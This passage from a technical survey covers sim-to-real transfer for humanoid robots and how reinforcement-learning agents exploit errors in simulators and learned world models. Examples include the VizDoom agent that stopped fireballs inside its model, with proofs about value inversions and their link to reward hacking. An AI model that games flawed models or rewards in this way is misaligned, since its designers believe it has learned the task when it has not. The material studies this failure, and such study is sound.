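*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit mathematically. It rewrites the equations of motion so that any change of parameters appears as an extra joint torque that depends on the robot's state. The simulator's formulas determine which extra torques parameter changes can produce. If real joints flex like springs and no formula includes flexing, no choice of mass or friction can reproduce it.

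Cha and colleagues conclude that randomisation succeeds only if the simulator can produce the real error. That seems too strict, because a policy can tolerate some errors that were absent from its training. Their own policies trained with ordinary randomisation walked on the real robot, even though no simulator reproduces its gearboxes exactly.

Their alternative is to produce a wider variety of errors. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network new random weights, which are never trained. At every step, the network receives the robot's state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres per joint, along with a force on the body. Half of the simulated robots train without the network, because they need to learn a proper gait.

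The team tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. The baseline was a policy trained with ordinary randomisation of friction, masses, motor properties and delay.

| Test in simulation | Randomised parameters | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, parameters within the baseline's training ranges | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Success rate, ranges widened by 10% | 89.5% | 98.4% |
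| Speed with springs added to the joints, when told to walk at 0.8 m/s | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The new method, which trains policies with random torques, did better than the baseline even within the ranges on which the baseline had trained. The spring test came closest to testing an error that none of the random draws in training included, and in it the new policy kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed. On the real robot, both methods did about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the baseline policies from every training run tested fell, while all those trained with the new method walked successfully.

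These results concern robustness, which is not quite the same as protection from exploitation. A random torque varies the simulator between episodes but does not fix its flaws. Sims's simulated swimmers, for example, could still have used the free energy that drove them in every episode.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

*System identification* means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Engineers record the commands sent to the robot and the motion that follows, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust masses, friction and delays until the two motions match as closely as possible. This finds the best parameters for the simulator's existing formulas, but the match may still be poor if those formulas leave something out.

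A learned *actuator model* replaces the simulator's formula for the motor with a neural network. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes one for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, that predicts each joint's torque from the joint's recent positions and velocities. The researchers had significant trouble transferring policies to the robot before they added this network. Training such a network normally requires torque measurements, but many humanoid robots lack reliable torque sensors.

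A *residual model* keeps the physics engine and learns only a correction to it. Fey and colleagues built one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. If f is the real robot's transition and f_sim the simulator's, they look for a correction μ that minimises the average of

‖f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a + μ(o))‖²

where o is a short history of each joint's motion and of how far it was from its target. The correction changes the command sent to the simulated motor, so the engine still computes all the forces and contacts.

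The team recorded six and a half minutes of walking on the real robot. They repeatedly set the simulator to a recorded moment, replayed the next half second of commands, and rewarded the network for making the simulated joints move as the real ones had. The starting position had to be right. If the feet were 2 millimetres too high, the network would learn to compensate for the wrong starting force instead of the motor's error. The researchers therefore trained more networks to infer from the joint readings how deep the simulated feet should sink. In a simulated test, 96.7% of the policies' runs lasted 20 seconds with this method, compared with 49.8% with a less careful estimate.

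They then froze the correction and trained new policies with it. For comparison, they trained policies in the uncorrected simulator with extra randomisation of the robot's properties. On the real robot, the running policy trained with the correction used 20% less torque at similar speeds. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the comparison policy overheated the motors and triggered a safety shutdown within seconds, while the policy trained with the correction kept running. In a task that required pulling with a set force, the error fell by 43%.

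The jumping experiment bears most directly on exploitation. Policies from the corrected and uncorrected simulators first learned to copy a recorded jump, and both worked on the real robot. Fey and colleagues then trained both further to jump higher. The policy from the uncorrected simulator now failed on landing, while the other jumped higher and landed stably. The researchers say this is consistent with exploitation of errors in the motor model. This is good evidence, because further training in the same simulator turned a policy that transferred to the real robot into one that did not. But higher jumps also land harder, so a previously harmless error could have caused the failure without helping the policy jump higher in simulation.

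The correction does not account for the effects of motor temperature or of one motor on another. A fitted model also needs new data when the hardware changes. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this need by adding a controller to the real motor that makes it respond like the simulated one. The researchers used this method to transfer policies to a robot arm, a robot with wheels on its legs and a walking humanoid.

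### What the corrections cost

A policy that has to work in very different worlds may not do especially well in any of them. In the earlier example, the robot gives up a sprint worth 10 for a walk worth 8, even if every real floor is grippy. *FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoid controllers, reports that broad randomisation often makes policies too conservative for this reason. Variation can also interfere with learning a particular style of movement. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to imitate human motion, therefore starts on flat ground and adds rough terrain only halfway through training.

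In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, argue that accurate simulators also have drawbacks. For example, parameters fitted in one physics engine may not work in another, so a team that has spent months fitting them would find it hard to switch. They also say that heavy randomisation has fallen out of practice, which looks exaggerated because *FADA* calls randomisation standard for humanoids.

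Their other objection is that realistic motors make it harder for a large robot to learn. In the usual set-up, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and a controller applies a torque proportional to the distance from the target. The constant, K_p, has to be large enough to hold the limb up against gravity. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that K_p grows with mass times length. If a robot becomes c times larger in every dimension, its mass grows by a factor of c³ and K_p by c⁴, but the maximum torque of its motors grows only by c³. Doubling the robot's size therefore multiplies K_p by 16 and the available torque by 8.

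Early in training, the policy tries random targets. In a light robot, the resulting stutter soon turns into quick little steps, from which the robot learns to stand and walk. In the robot twice the size, a target half as far away takes the motor's full torque, so many random actions just push the motors to their limits. A designer can lower K_p to make learning easier, but then the policy transfers badly.

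They propose separating the two jobs. A first policy learns in an idealised simulator with a low K_p and no delay, joint friction or torque limits, while a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in the carefully fitted simulator, with a reward for following the predicted poses. They used this method to train a walking policy for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. They compared the predicted and actual joint positions, but reported no success rates or training times for comparison with the usual method, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

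In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) agree that randomisation makes exploration harder, but show that faster algorithms can offset much of this difficulty. They trained walking policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card while varying masses, friction and delays and adding rough ground and frequent pushes. Their robots, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, are much smaller than Apollo, so these experiments don't test the argument about size.

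An idealised simulator is also easier to exploit, since a robot without torque limits can learn movements that no motor could produce. Morgenstein and colleagues' second stage should catch many of these, because the new policy has to reproduce the movement with realistic motors, but it will miss any that the fitted simulator wrongly allows.

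## How agents exploit errors in learned dynamics models

An engineer can find the line of code in a physics engine that lets a foot sink into the floor, but an error in a learned dynamics model can't be traced to a line of code because the model's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of fitted parameters. The main evidence that these parameters are right is that the model predicts recorded transitions well. This evidence covers only situations like those in the recordings, and a policy trained in the model can reach others.

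### What the fit measures

The training data are triples (s, a, s′) of a state, an action and the state that followed. Many models output a probability distribution over next states, usually a best guess and a margin of error for each number in the state. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the training objective as

max over θ of Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

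where θ stands for the network's parameters and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. This sum, the *log-likelihood*, rises when the model gives a higher probability to what actually happened. If the margin of error is fixed, maximising the log-likelihood amounts to minimising the squared prediction error.

A situation therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. In a dataset of 10,000 transitions, a situation that occurs ten times supplies 0.1% of the terms in the sum. One that never occurs supplies none, so the model can be very wrong about it without increasing the sum.

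Engineers who fit models of machines traditionally design experiments that cover every combination of state and action. This is feasible for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, because four numbers describe the state and one describes the action. Lambert and colleagues used an evenly spaced grid with seven values for each number, or 16,807 points. The HalfCheetah task has more than twenty such numbers, and the same grid over only twenty would need about 80 quadrillion points.

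In practice, the data come from policies pursuing a goal, so they cluster along the routes those policies take. When Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models on such data, the models' errors on the grid grew rapidly during training.

### Selection of optimistic errors

Even if a model's errors favour no policy in particular, a search will tend to choose a policy whose return the model overestimates. Suppose 100 policies would each return 10 in the real environment, and the model predicts their returns with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted return. The largest of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the predicted return of the chosen policy is about 15, although its real return is 10.

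| Policies compared | Average prediction for the chosen policy | Its real return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 10 |

Simulation optimisation bias arises in the same way, but a designer can reduce it by sampling more simulated worlds. Running more rollouts in a single fitted model does not correct the model's errors.

The agent in this example loses nothing by its choice, because all the policies are equally good. If it could also choose the policy that collected the data, whose true return is 12, the model would predict that return correctly because it has plenty of data on that policy. But at least one of the other 100 predictions would almost certainly be higher, so the agent would choose a policy that returns only 10.

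Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, split the result of such a switch into three terms:

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − error for the new policy − error for the old policy

Here the new policy improves on the old one by 3 in the model, from 12 to 15. The model's error is 5 for the new policy and 0 for the old one. Subtracting both errors from the improvement gives 3 − 5 − 0 = −2, which exactly matches the agent's loss of 2. Policy optimisation increases the improvement in the model but does not limit either error.

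Policy search usually makes many small adjustments to one policy rather than comparing independent candidates. The model makes mostly the same errors on similar policies, so 10,000 adjustments give the search much less to choose from than 10,000 independent policies would. But each adjustment moves the policy towards a higher predicted return, whether the increase comes from better behaviour or from a growing error in the model.

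### Moving to where data are thin

In the example, the errors were equally large for all 100 policies. A fitted model's errors are usually larger where data are scarce, and this biases the choice towards unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose 50 of the policies stay close to the data, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 50 move away from it, where the standard deviation is 4. The highest predicted return is then about 11 among the familiar policies and about 19 among the unfamiliar ones.

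Changing the goal can also take an agent away from its model's training data. Lambert and colleagues took models from an agent that had learned to balance the pole with the cart at the centre of its track, then used them to balance the pole with the cart at other positions. This worked close to the centre, but performance fell further out, where there was less training data.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the effect of this shift in a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over 22 towers. The early version of the world model had trained on games played by other agents. On those data, it predicted about the right rate of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. On 100 games played by Kieto's final policy, the same model predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and 29% of the falls it predicted happened. After 200 time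 steps, its predictions of the heroes' and towers' health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

These errors favoured the policy, because its reward included points for destroying towers. However, the final policy did its later training in refitted versions of the model, so the comparison is better evidence of distribution shift than of a search for this particular error.

Heroes in the refitted model still died only 42% as often as in the real game, which may have encouraged the policy trained there to take heavy risks. It lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed, while the agent supplied with the game loses fewer than one. Kieto presents this explanation as an inference that still needs an experiment, partly because an earlier policy already played in much the same way.

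### Compounding errors

A rollout in a learned model feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. The model therefore adds a new error at every step to whatever has become of the old ones. If each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by a factor L, the total after H steps is

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

The factor L depends on the system. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl ends up in the same place from slightly different starts, so L is below 1. A pole balanced upright moves further from its predicted position as it falls, so L is above 1. The table gives the total for an error of 1 centimetre per step.

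| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |

Fröhlich and colleagues point out that small prediction errors compound over a rollout even for the policy that collected the data. With a new policy, the model's errors are larger from the start, and each one can carry the rollout further from the data, where the next prediction is even worse.

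*Rollback* (2026) describes a long rollout of this kind in a curling task. In the real recording, the first stone came to rest in the middle of the target. The world model had moved it to the edge of the target by step 130, given the same actions. At step 215, the model put the second stone inside the target while the real one was still sliding. The stones' positions determine the score, so the policy trained on wrong scores for these shots.

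### Rewards for states that cannot exist

After enough errors, a rollout can reach a state that the real environment never produces. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, asks what reward an agent should receive in such a state. The example is Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for a hit, or 20 if the hit is in the centre of a target. The explosion on screen shows how much the agent has earned.

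Talvitie's dynamics model predicted each pixel of the next frame from a small patch of pixels around it. When a bullet was about to hit a target, the patches around some of the target's pixels were too small to include the bullet, so the model drew an explosion in part of the target and left the rest intact. This picture never occurs in the game, so no amount of recorded play would include its reward, and a reward function that is correct for every real state could still assign it any value.

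In the experiment, a "perfect" reward function rewarded the game's real explosions and gave nothing for malformed ones. The agent planned by running 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each possible action. Because the model rarely drew a proper explosion, the rollouts usually included the penalty for shooting but not the reward for hitting, and the planner failed. This was not exploitation, because the error made shooting look worse than it was. If the reward function had given too much for malformed images, a search could have selected actions that led to them.

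*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) used a language model to simulate a text adventure game. When the agent tried to dance in a closet, the simulator replied that it couldn't dance there, but wrongly added ten points to the agent's score. In its next output, the agent took this as evidence that amusing actions earn points.

Talvitie's remedy is to fit the reward function to the model's own mistakes. The program runs the game and the model side by side with the same actions. At each step it pairs the model's state z with the reward from the real state s, and trains the reward function R̂ to minimise the average of

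|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

A half-drawn explosion then gets the reward for the real hit. In Shooter, combining this with a dynamics model also trained on its own rollouts gave results comparable to planning with a perfect model. Talvitie's guarantees assume that the game is deterministic and that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the state. The second assumption holds for random rollouts but not for a trained policy, which chooses actions based on the states the model predicts.

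In another version of Shooter, the centres of the targets moved from side to side, but the model received only one frame, which didn't show their direction. The frame contained enough information to predict every other pixel. With ordinary training, errors at the centres still spread through the rollouts and made them useless for planning.

### The VizDoom experiment

These problems occurred together in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 experiment, which trained an agent entirely inside a learned model. The task, Take Cover, comes from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay still. Its return is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of more than 750 time steps over 100 games.

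Their agent had three components:

- V, for vision, compressed each frame into 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, was a recurrent neural network, which carries a *hidden state* from step to step as a running memory. From the current 64 numbers, the action and its hidden state, it predicted a probability distribution over the next 64 numbers and the probability that the agent would die.
- C, the controller, chose the action from a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and M's hidden state. It had only 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million parameters in M.

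Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train V and then M. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for weights for C that made the agent survive as long as possible inside M. The search did not use the real game. A random policy survives about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little of the long survival that the search selected for.

In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. No movement does this in the real game. The learned model, M, had learned which frames tend to follow which, and some sequences of actions led M into states from which it predicted no fireballs.

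Ha and Schmidhuber thought that access to M's hidden state made such sequences easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but C received the numbers M used to compute what would happen next, and could influence those numbers through its actions. The same access also helped in their car-racing task, where it raised the average score in the actual game from 632 to 906. All the VizDoom controllers they scored had this access, so the results don't show how much it helped C exploit M's errors.

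Their remedy was to make M more random. M's distribution was a mixture of five bell curves, which let it represent distinct outcomes such as a monster firing or holding still. To continue a rollout, the program picks one of the curves at random and draws the next 64 numbers from it. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random both steps are. In the usual method, the program raises each curve's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. It also widens the curves as τ rises.

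If M gives a 10% chance that a monster fires, that chance stays the same at τ = 1, rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15, and falls to about one in 3 billion at τ = 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game. The figures after the ± signs show the spread between games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the real game | Steps survived in the model |
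|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2086 ± 140 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2060 ± 277 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1145 ± 690 |
| 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 |
| Random policy | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | 820 ± 58 | – |

At the lowest temperature, τ = 0.1, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the real game. This row may involve the least cheating, although it looks like the clearest case. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every policy then gets the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing between policies and the controller doesn't learn to dodge. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model that gives every policy the same return trivial, and its definition of exploitation doesn't apply to such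 a model because there is no ranking of policies to reverse.

Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, so the agent had something to dodge. It also disturbed M's state at every step, which made it harder for the agent to keep fireballs from forming by making a precise sequence of movements. At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller survived longer in the real game.

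With too much noise, fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Survival then depended less on the agent's actions, so it gave the search less information to learn from. The controller trained at τ = 1.30 survived for fewer steps on average than the one trained at 1.15, though its results varied much less from game to game.

The scores inside the model were no guide to choosing the temperature. They were highest at τ = 0.10, where the real score was lowest, and only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was better. The exact best value is uncertain because the spreads describe variation between games, not between training runs. But the gap between the low temperatures and the rest is much too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

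### Objective mismatch

Making the model more accurate overall doesn't necessarily fix the errors that matter to the agent. In VizDoom, V reproduced the pattern of bricks on the walls, which didn't matter, while M couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. The training of V and M rewarded accurate predictions without regard to which details affected survival. Lambert and colleagues call this problem *objective mismatch*, because the model is fitted to maximise the likelihood of the data, but the agent uses it to choose actions that earn a high return.

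Researchers trained 1,000 models for cart-pole and 2,400 for HalfCheetah to test how closely a model's log-likelihood is related to the reward an agent earns by planning with it. PETS, the agent that later learned to cartwheel, planned with each model, and the researchers measured the correlation between its reward and the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

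| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, cart-pole | Correlation with reward, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| From expert control | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| From PETS as it learned | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

At the highest figure, 0.59, likelihood accounts for about a third of the variation in reward. Covering the whole state space didn't help, probably because most states have little to do with the task.

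In a more direct test, Lambert and colleagues started with a cart-pole model that let an agent earn a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of the data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well and differ greatly in how well an agent can plan with them. The test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the worse one, because the researchers deliberately looked for it.

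Both the correlations and the course of ordinary training suggest that the problem also occurs without sabotage. In some cart-pole runs, the reward peaked and then declined while the model's error on held-out data was still falling. A researcher who stopped training at the lowest error would have chosen a model that was worse for control than an earlier one.

Objective mismatch is broader than exploitation, because a planner can also do badly when the model underrates a good action, as in Shooter. Some inaccuracies are also harmless. The VizDoom agent trained in a model that miscounted the monsters, yet it learned to dodge fireballs in the real game. The formal bounds on planning error avoid objective mismatch only by limiting the model's error in every state the policy might reach, and a low average error on recorded data does not guarantee that limit.

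Measuring a model's accuracy over whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps brings the test somewhat closer to how a planner uses the model. For HalfCheetah, this raised the correlation between accuracy and reward from 0.49 to 0.63, although larger test batches alone raised it to 0.54. For cart-pole, using whole trajectories made almost no difference.

Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to transitions near the best route through the task. With small datasets, this improved the cart-pole agent's reward. Training only on points very close to the route lowered the reward, because the planner strayed into nearby states where the model had too little training data. The method also requires knowing the best route in advance, in which case the agent would have little need to plan.

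## How much model error a planner can tolerate

If a model's error stays below a known limit for every state and action, the *simulation lemma* limits how far the model's predicted return for any policy can be from the real one. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an agent that explores an unknown environment. Their agent counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. It merges all other states into a single dead end with no reward, then plans in this partial model. The lemma ensures that the predicted returns are close to the actual returns among the known states, so the agent can decide whether to collect reward there or explore.

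Kearns and Singh wanted to show that the experience such an agent needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but their formula isn't practical. With discounted rewards, the number of visits it requires to each state grows with the eighth power of the horizon, so planning twice as far ahead takes 256 times as many visits. Later versions of the lemma are much less demanding.

### Where the squared horizon comes from

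Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 3% of moves in reality but on only 2% in the model. The model then puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, and its error for that move is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions. Assume also that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form of the lemma. In terms of the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), it is

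|real return − predicted return| ≤ γδh²

At each step, the model sends the agent to a wrong state with probability at most δ. The agent can then lose all its later reward, which is worth at most h. This can happen at about h steps, so the expected loss is at most about h × δ × h, which grows with the square of the horizon.

One factor of h disappears if the agent receives a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, because a mistake then changes the score by at most 1, however early it happens. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives such a bound for agents that choose among candidate actions. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to the number of simulated steps and any error in the final scoring.

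Lobel and Parr show that the squared formula overcounts. Once the simulated agent has ended up in the wrong state, it can't go wrong a second time, but the formula adds another δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, the total passes 100% after 100 steps. Their proof instead follows the overlap, which is the share of probability that the real and simulated agents have in common. At least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. Only the rest can contribute to the error. Adding up the steps gives

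|real return − predicted return| ≤ h − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Squared formula | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

For a 1% model error and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the squared formula limits the resulting error in return to ten times the largest possible return. Lobel and Parr's limit is lower, but it is still nine tenths of the largest possible return.

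No bound that uses only δ and γ can be tighter, because a simple example reaches this one exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has probability δ at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. With h = 100 and δ = 0.01, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is about 50. Discounting is mathematically the same as a small chance that the episode ends at each step, and here the model's error adds to that chance.

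These limits apply to one policy at a time. If the error for any policy is at most B, the model's estimate may be up to B too low for the best policy and up to B too high for the one that training chooses. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best by as much as 2B.

### How loose the limits are

Actual errors are usually much smaller than the simulation lemma allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated test in which a planner decides when to replace an engine. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the predicted value of the best policy was off by 0.50 on average, while the lemma allowed an error of up to 14.0. With 5,000 observations, the average error was 0.036 and the lemma allowed up to 1.02. Despite these errors, the planner chose the right policy in all 200 runs at every sample size.

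The lemma is even less informative about a robot with continuous positions. A model that always places the robot 1 millimetre from its true position never predicts exactly the right state, so δ = 1. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure the error as a distance instead. Their limit depends on the factor L by which errors compound, which here includes the policy's reaction to them. It is proportional to

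h / (1 − γL)

At γ = 0.9, this is 18 for L = 0.5, 100 for L = 1 and 1,000 for L = 1.1. Once L reaches 1/γ, or about 1.11, the formula gives no limit, and Timor and colleagues leave that case open. A robot that has to balance may well be such a case.

In tests on 525 simulated cases, some of them artificial systems and the rest standard linear control problems, the actual error never exceeded the limit. The limit was typically about 65 times the actual error, but in the worst cases the two were almost equal. A designer who insisted on this guarantee would therefore reject many models that work well, but relying on the usual 65-fold margin would occasionally be badly wrong.

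### Planning less far ahead

The task determines how much future rewards count, but a designer can plan with a lower discount factor than the task's. People often do this to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that it can also give a better policy when the model is learned from little data.

Their explanation is that a short horizon limits overfitting. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so apart from ties, the same policy is best whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of transitions. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies that pick one action per state, and at γ close to 1, at least 256 of them could be best. Random errors in the model then have more ways to make the wrong policy look best.

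Suppose the true effective horizon is h\*, the planner uses a shorter horizon h, and the model comes from n observations of every action in every state. With high probability, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

(h\* − h) + 2h² · c/√n

where c depends on the numbers of states, actions and candidate policies. The term h\* − h is the cost of ignoring distant rewards. The other term is the cost of trusting an estimated model, and it contains the squared horizon again. If c stays fixed, the sum is smallest at h = √n/(4c), so a hundred times as much data justifies planning ten times as far ahead.

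The formula is a better guide to this trend than to the actual loss. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, c is about 2.6. With 10,000 observations of each action in each state and a true horizon of 100, the formula gives a best planning horizon of about 10 steps, but its upper bound on the loss is still 95 out of a possible 100.

Experiments by Jiang and colleagues support the trend. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged policies at γ = 0.99. Each dataset contained between 5 and 50 runs of ten random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, averaging between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. These problems probably suit short planning, because every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and its effects soon fade. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due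 to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines which features of the rewards and transitions limit the loss from planning over too short a horizon when the model is accurate.

A shorter horizon also helped a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of rollouts to estimate the value of each action. In RockSample, a standard test problem, an intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

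Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the discount factor by cross-validation. The designer fits one model to part of the data, plans in it with several discount factors, and scores the resulting policies in another model fitted to the rest. In their random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size.

However, both parts of the data come from the same recordings. If no recorded move ran into the maze wall, both models may predict the same gap in it. A lower discount factor wouldn't help either, because it favours the shorter route even more. The four-move shortcut through the wall has 2.3 times the predicted return of the twelve-move corridor at γ = 0.9, and 256 times at γ = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this error, because it deals with noise in estimates based on n observations of every action, and here the data contain no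 observations of moves into the wall.

### When two models rank policies differently

An error in the predicted return does no harm by itself if the model still ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by ranking alone. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

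where J is the expected return. The paper calls this a *value inversion*. In the maze, π takes the corridor and π′ heads for the wall. Robust decision processes, by contrast, guard against the worst return over a set of possible transitions, without regard to ranking.

Two kinds of wrong model are not exploitable under this definition. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same return, like the VizDoom model whose monsters never fired. An *equivalent* model may predict the wrong returns but ranks all the policies correctly. The paper's main theorem is that every other wrong model is exploitable if the real environment isn't trivial and the set of policies is large enough. The set is large enough if it contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

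The proof compares gradients. With finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of probabilities, much like the settings of a row of dials. The gradient gives the rate at which the return changes as each dial turns. Suppose there are two dials:

| Change | Real return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| First dial up by 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Second dial up by 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| First dial down by 0.01 and second dial up by 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

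The combined change lowers the real return and raises the predicted one, so the policies before and after it form a value inversion. Such a combination exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way for every policy in the open subset. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. The agreement therefore extends to all policies, and the two models are equivalent.

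The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Two models that are not equivalent must disagree about some pair of policies, but the disagreement may only be that one model predicts a tie where the other doesn't. The theorem shows that the models must also rank some pair in opposite orders. This matters in practice because a learned model is unlikely to rank every possible policy correctly.

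The result also holds if the set includes only policies within a chosen margin of the best return, or only policies that choose one action in each state with at least, say, 99% probability, so a designer can't rule out inversions by discarding bad or indecisive policies. But if all the policies are within 0.1 of the best real return, choosing a worse one over a better one lowers the real return by at most 0.1.

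A model can also contain an inversion that training never finds. If it reverses the order of two mediocre policies, this does no harm as long as training settles on a third that is better than both. The engine-replacement models were almost certainly exploitable in this sense, since none would have been exact, yet planning in them gave the right policy every time.

The theorem also assumes that the action probabilities in each state can vary independently. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom controller had far fewer weights than there were possible states, so the set of policies it could represent contains no open subset. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but an earlier version of that agent still exploited errors in its learned world model.

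### Links to reward hacking

Researchers had already proved a similar theorem for reward hacking, but their proof relied on a policy's return being linear in the rewards. If every reward doubles, so does the return. Returns aren't linear in the transition probabilities, so the new proof uses gradients instead. It also covers reward hacking, which is a value inversion between two reward functions rather than two transition models.

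A short construction proves that every case of exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. We count how often each of the two policies takes each action in each state of the real environment, with later actions counting for less. We then subtract the better policy's counts from the worse policy's counts and use the differences as rewards. In the maze, this rewards the robot for pushing against the wall and penalizes it for walking down the corridor, so the wall policy scores higher even though the walls are solid. The construction doesn't work in reverse, as the earlier example of a reward for choosing "east" shows.

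The two problems also differ when a designer compares only a few finished policies. For almost any finite set of policies and any reward function, a second reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by turning a preference into a tie. This is not true of transition models. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms at random, and the only reward is 1 for pressing the left button in the first room or the right button in the second. One policy always presses the rewarded button, one always presses the other, and one presses left in both rooms. Wherever the buttons send the agent next, the first policy gets the most reward, the second gets none and the third falls in between, so all transition models rank the three in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open whether any simple conditions determine when a finite set of policies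 is safe.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives a simple sufficient test. If every predicted return is within B of the real one and the best candidate beats the next best by more than 2B, the planner picks the best one. The test fails when the candidates are nearly equal, but then a wrong choice loses little return. The test gives no reassurance when B is large.

### The safe horizon

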